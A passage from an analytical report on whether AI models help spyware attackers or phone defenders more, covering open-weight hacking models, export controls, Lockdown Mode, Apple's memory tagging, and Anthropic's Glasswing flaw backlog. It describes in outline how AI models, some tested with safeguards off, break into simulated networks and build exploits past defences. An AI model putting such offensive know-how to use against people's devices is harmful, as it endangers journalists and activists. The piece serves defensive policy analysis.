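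The largest such models need hardware that many individuals can't get, but a national security service should have little trouble getting it. The model files are free, and AISI estimated that a long attempt to hack its simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the Claude models whose performance it matched. Websites can remove a dangerous model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier for casual users, but removal doesn't affect a government that already has a copy.

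### Export rules for AI

Governments can restrict AI exports in several ways. The United States limits sales of the advanced chips used to train and run models, and IAPS wants it to continue because more computing power makes AI hacking more effective. The US government also reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations to Project Glasswing, and in June 2026 it blocked foreigners from using Mythos and Fable. By September Anthropic was calling Fable its top generally accessible model, so that restriction may have been eased.

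These measures can slow foreign developers and keep foreign agencies off American servers, but they don't reach Chinese open-weight models, which China's own rules could. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

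The exemption for public technology leaves GLM-5.3 available to everyone, but it is less certain that future models will be. If Beijing used the licences to hold back its best hacking models, the supply of strong open-weight models could shrink. But Beijing could also license those models selectively to friendly governments, as Israel did with Pegasus. The ministry said that one of its aims was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

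Unlike a spyware licence, a licence to publish a model's files can't limit who gets them, because there is no list of buyers to check after publication.

### What a few months are worth

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time a particular user needs to get an adequate substitute by any route, so a six-month gap doesn't delay every government by six months. A security service that buys stolen access to a hosted model may barely have to wait, while one that insists on using its own computers has to wait for an open-weight model. A service that only wants to read an activist's messages can buy spyware now, so withholding an AI model may cost it money without keeping it from reading them.

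*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that restrictions delay particular exploits and products more than they delay the general spread of hacking ability. The Mythos case fits this well. On updated devices, a government starting work with GLM-5.3 could not exploit any flaw that Glasswing's members had found and fixed before late August, but it could still search for the flaws that remained.

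Some experts doubt that even a complete leak of Mythos Preview would have been a disaster. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that it would have sped up existing problems without causing a sudden jump in risk. He noted that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it.

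Lambert was looking for failures of public infrastructure, which people notice quickly. Spyware harms a small number of people who usually don't know about it, and investigators have sometimes needed years to find the victims. A quiet first month or so after GLM-5.3's release is therefore weak evidence about what governments have done with the model.

The best closed models are now much more capable than Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model that good by about the middle of 2027, though AISI has said it doesn't know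 whether the gap will change.

A government confined to open-weight models would then always be searching for flaws with tools several months older than those Apple and Google have. That lag protects only people whose phones receive the companies' fixes in the meantime.

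## Does AI protect phones faster than it helps attack them?

AI helps both sides, and the balance probably differs from phone to phone. People with a recent iPhone who install updates promptly have the best chance of becoming harder to hack. People with old phones may become easier to hack, because with AI it takes less work to attack flaws that newer phones no longer have. There is too little public data to measure either effect directly.

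### What each side has in its favour

A phone maker can search its own source code with AI before release, while attackers usually have to work from the finished product. Each fix protects every phone that installs the update. The maker also doesn't have to find every flaw in an exploit chain, because fixing any one of them makes the attack fail.

A spyware vendor needs only one working exploit chain, and it can keep others in reserve. The Atlantic Council writes that NSO reportedly held several zero-day exploits and switched between them as companies released patches. A patch doesn't protect a phone until the owner installs it. Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI has shortened the time they need to exploit it.

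Defenders also have to work more carefully than attackers. A bad patch can break millions of phones, so engineers have to test each patch before releasing it, whereas an exploit that sometimes fails can still sell.

### Lockdown Mode

Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022 for people who expect sophisticated attackers to target them. It protects a phone by restricting features, which leaves strangers with less code to attack. According to *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* (Adorno, 2026), the phone blocks most kinds of message attachment, link previews, some web technologies, and FaceTime calls from anyone the owner hasn't called in the past 30 days.

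In March 2026 Apple told TechCrunch that it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device with Lockdown Mode on. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill of Amnesty International said his team hadn't seen evidence of one either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) reports that Apple still knew of no such case in August.

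An attack that left no trace wouldn't appear in that record, and if few targets use Lockdown Mode, investigators would see few attacks on it. Coruna's code stops when it detects Lockdown Mode, which spares the phone's owner but doesn't prove that its exploits would have failed. The developers may have wanted to avoid people who were likely to have their phones examined.

On 3 November 2026 Calif posted a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. Calif sent a malicious PDF over AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files between nearby devices, and the phone's user accepted it. The attack jailbroke the phone, removing Apple's restrictions, and the jailbreak survived an update to iOS 27.2.

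Adorno calls this the first confirmation that hackers can bypass Lockdown Mode. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), a news report by the anoni.net community, is more cautious, because Calif had published no technical details and the jailbreak might have been in place before the recording began. Calif's earlier work makes a fake unlikely, but the attack requires the user to accept a file from someone nearby, which makes it much less dangerous than a zero-click attack.

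Google has a similar option for Android called Advanced Protection mode, which SecurityWeek describes as a way to block spyware and other attacks.

### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Lockdown Mode protects only people who turn it on, but Memory Integrity Enforcement, Apple's hardware protection for memory, is always on in every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how the phone puts a secret tag on small blocks of memory that programs use. A program must present the matching tag to read or write to a block. Suppose two neighbouring blocks are tagged blue and green. A program with the blue tag can fill the blue block, but if its data spills over into the green one, the tags don't match and the phone stops it. FORCEDENTRY began with a spill of this kind.

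The phone also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block. This stops another common attack, in which a program uses an old reference to a block that now holds different data.

Apple's hackers attacked the system from 2020 to 2025, first on paper and later on prototype chips. They tried to adapt exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones, but couldn't get any of them to work. Replacing the broken parts with new flaws didn't help, because the protection blocked too many steps at once. When a patch breaks one link in a chain, a spyware vendor can use AI to look for one new flaw, but against this system the vendor would have to rebuild most of the chain.

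These are a company's tests of its own product. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which helps journalists with digital security, called the feature Apple's best iPhone security improvement in years, but this was an opinion and not a test result. The best outside evidence is the exploit that Calif built with Mythos Preview, within a week of finding the flaws, that got past the same protection on a Mac. Calif expects AI to keep finding flaws that can be exploited despite such defences.

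Attackers can also avoid the protections that are hardest to defeat by targeting one app or service instead of the whole phone. Charrier and colleagues saw some attackers succeed this way in 2025 using fewer flaws, or even a single one. Apple offers its memory protection for other companies' apps, but each developer has to adopt it. Calif's WeChat worm took over an account on an iPhone 17e, which belongs to the generation of phones in which Apple introduced the protection.

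### Safer programming languages

Memory-safe languages prevent most memory mistakes when the programmer writes the code, so the phone has fewer to catch later. Apple writes new code in Swift, its own memory-safe language, and uses it to rewrite selected older parts.

Memory errors made up roughly 35 percent of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, according to Charrier and colleagues. That figure covers all kinds of products, including office network equipment, which often has simpler flaws. Removing memory errors should help phones more than the figure suggests, because Apple says the known spyware chains against iPhones, Android and Windows all exploit them. But rewriting code takes years, and some of the riskiest code is old, like the decoder for a 1990s image format that NSO attacked in FORCEDENTRY.

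### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Firefox is the most encouraging case of AI-assisted defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) points out that the work took more than 100 developers about two months.

One month into Project Glasswing, most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

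Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Android depends on such code. Fixes for these projects came slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and they had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

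By November the gap was much wider. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. Garrity used Anthropic's public ledger:

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Total that Anthropic reports | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
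| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

In the eight weeks before that, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

VulnCheck's count of 217 is too low, however. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws with a published fix, including those whose maintainers never replied to Anthropic. That is only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. Apple and Google are partners, so the backlog doesn't show how quickly they fix the phone software they write themselves.

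Some of the backlog isn't dangerous. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, and he hadn't decided on the rest. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

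Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This could mean that most were of little use to attackers, or that fixes arrived in time. A count of known attacks may also miss some spyware attacks.

AI can both find flaws and write patches, but so far it writes patches less reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated vulnerabilities. The models seldom fixed a vulnerability completely without breaking something else in the program. Often they blocked some of an attacker's possible routes and left others open.

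Companies with their own engineers can patch flaws faster. Businesses using Anthropic's security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their fixing their own code. Phone makers also maintain much of their own software. In June, Apple announced that because of AI it would release security fixes well ahead of its major system updates, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple accelerates security updates to counter AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

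### Do both sides find the same flaws?

A fix stops an attacker only if it removes a flaw that the attacker would have used. If an iPhone contains thousands of flaws and each search finds a different handful, Apple could fix hundreds and leave a spyware vendor's exploits working.

Anthropic's ledger listed about 1,650 duplicates by November, which suggests that other people find some of the same flaws. VulnCheck attributes the duplicates to delay, because the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If that is right, attackers would probably have found many of the flaws that maintainers fix, which makes the fixes more valuable, but attackers may also already know about flaws in the backlog. Some duplicates, however, may just be flaws that Anthropic listed twice.

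The maintainer of radare2, a free tool for analysing programs, had a different experience. The maintainer, who writes under the name pancake, works on the program mostly alone, as a hobby. He says he had already searched the code with OpenAI's security tool and fixed everything it found. He then received 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner in one night, and spotted no false alarms among them.

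The 372 reports show that a new model can find flaws even when an earlier one found none. To stay ahead, a phone maker would have to repeat its search with each new model before attackers can use a comparable one, then get the fixes onto phones.

### A worked example of exposure

The number of phones open to attack through a flaw depends on how quickly the maker finds and fixes it, and how quickly owners install the fix.

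Suppose an attacker discovers a flaw in a phone that a million people own. Every phone is vulnerable until the maker releases a fix. Half the owners install it that day, another 400,000 do so 30 days later, and the last 100,000 never do. The two-week repair time in the first two rows is Anthropic's average for serious open-source flaws. The other numbers are invented.

| Time to find and fix | Fix released | Phones open on day 30 | On day 90 | On day 180 |
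|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days to find, 14 to fix | Day 74 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 days to find, 14 to fix | Day 24 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 days to find, 120 to fix | Day 130 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

With AI, the maker in the second row finds the flaw 50 days sooner and protects most of its customers much earlier. The maker in the third row finds it just as fast, but the report waits in a backlog, so its customers end up worse off than those of the slow maker in the first row.

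A second attacker might learn about the flaw only from the fix. If writing an exploit takes 40 days, only the 100,000 phones that never update are still vulnerable when it is ready. If AI cuts that to one day, 500,000 are vulnerable. AI therefore makes waiting a few weeks to update much more dangerous, even when the maker has done everything right.

A government usually wants to break into one particular phone. If its target installs updates at the same rate as everyone else, the chance that the phone is still vulnerable is 50 percent in the first month after the fix and 10 percent after that. The attack may also need other flaws, which would make it less likely to work.

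### Is hacking a phone getting harder?

Web browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days that Google counted in 2025, a record low. Charrier and colleagues think this means that browser defences are working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. To break out of a browser's sandbox, attackers targeted the operating system or hardware underneath instead of the sandbox itself. On some Android phones, they attacked the software for the graphics chip.

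Those figures stop in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they can't show what the newest models have changed. In August 2026, Apple customers in 110 countries reportedly received warnings of suspected spyware attacks. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab called the scale and geographic spread of public posts about the warnings "pretty unprecedented". There may have been more attacks, or Apple may have become better at spotting them.

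Exploit prices should rise as phones become harder to hack, but the public prices are hard to compare because they are for different things. Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a way into iPhones, while XBOW's Chrome chain, which was valued at $250,000 in 2026, attacked a Windows computer. The gap may reflect only that a browser attack on a computer is worth less than an attack on an iPhone, rather than a collapse in prices. Apple gave no source for its figure of "millions of dollars" for a spyware chain, and it benefits if attacks on its phones sound expensive.

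Year-to-year changes in a vendor's price for the same service would be a better measure. Intellexa's 2022 price covered a year of replacement exploits, so it reflected how often the company expected to lose them. A similar offer from 2026 would show whether replacing exploits had become more expensive, though a higher price could also reflect greater demand.

### People with old phones and little help

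The newest protections reach people who buy new phones. Memory Integrity Enforcement needs a chip that iPhones released before 2025 don't have. In November 2026, the newest version of iOS ran on the iPhone 11 and later, while the iPhone XS and XR received fixes for an older version.

Installing every update may not be enough to protect an older phone. The campaign that Sekoia discovered in October 2026 and linked to Russian spies included an attack that chained two flaws in iOS 16.7. Sekoia reported that both had fixes, but *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* found only one in the Apple security notices it checked for that version. Nobody has said whether the attack works with the other flaw alone.

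Software updates cannot fix some flaws. In June 2026, researchers published one in the code that runs first when iPhones with A12 or A13 chips start up (Mendes, 2026, *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*). That code is permanently written into the chip, and the A12 dates from 2018. Attackers normally need to connect a cable to the phone to exploit this kind of flaw, so it is more useful to police who have seized a phone than to someone attacking from abroad.

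Android owners depend on more companies for updates. Update schedules vary with the device, the manufacturer and the mobile operator, and older phones can't always run newer versions. One of the Android flaws used in the campaign Sekoia found was in software for a Qualcomm graphics chip. Google had listed a fix in August 2025, more than a year before Sekoia found the attacks.

Lockdown Mode can help people with older iPhones because it is free and works on any iPhone with iOS 16 or later. The Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends it to anyone who can't update to a version that is safe from Coruna. Apple says very few people need the mode, and Adorno tells most readers they probably have no reason to use it. That advice made more sense when only governments had such exploits, but thieves now use them too, so the mode could also protect an ordinary person with an old phone.

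But the mode blocks things that some likely targets need. A reporter may rely on documents that strangers send, and a lawyer may have to answer calls from people who have just been arrested. They need help deciding which risks to accept, or setting up a second phone for contact with strangers. Large news organisations can pay for that help, but a local activist who gets a warning from Apple may have nobody to ask.
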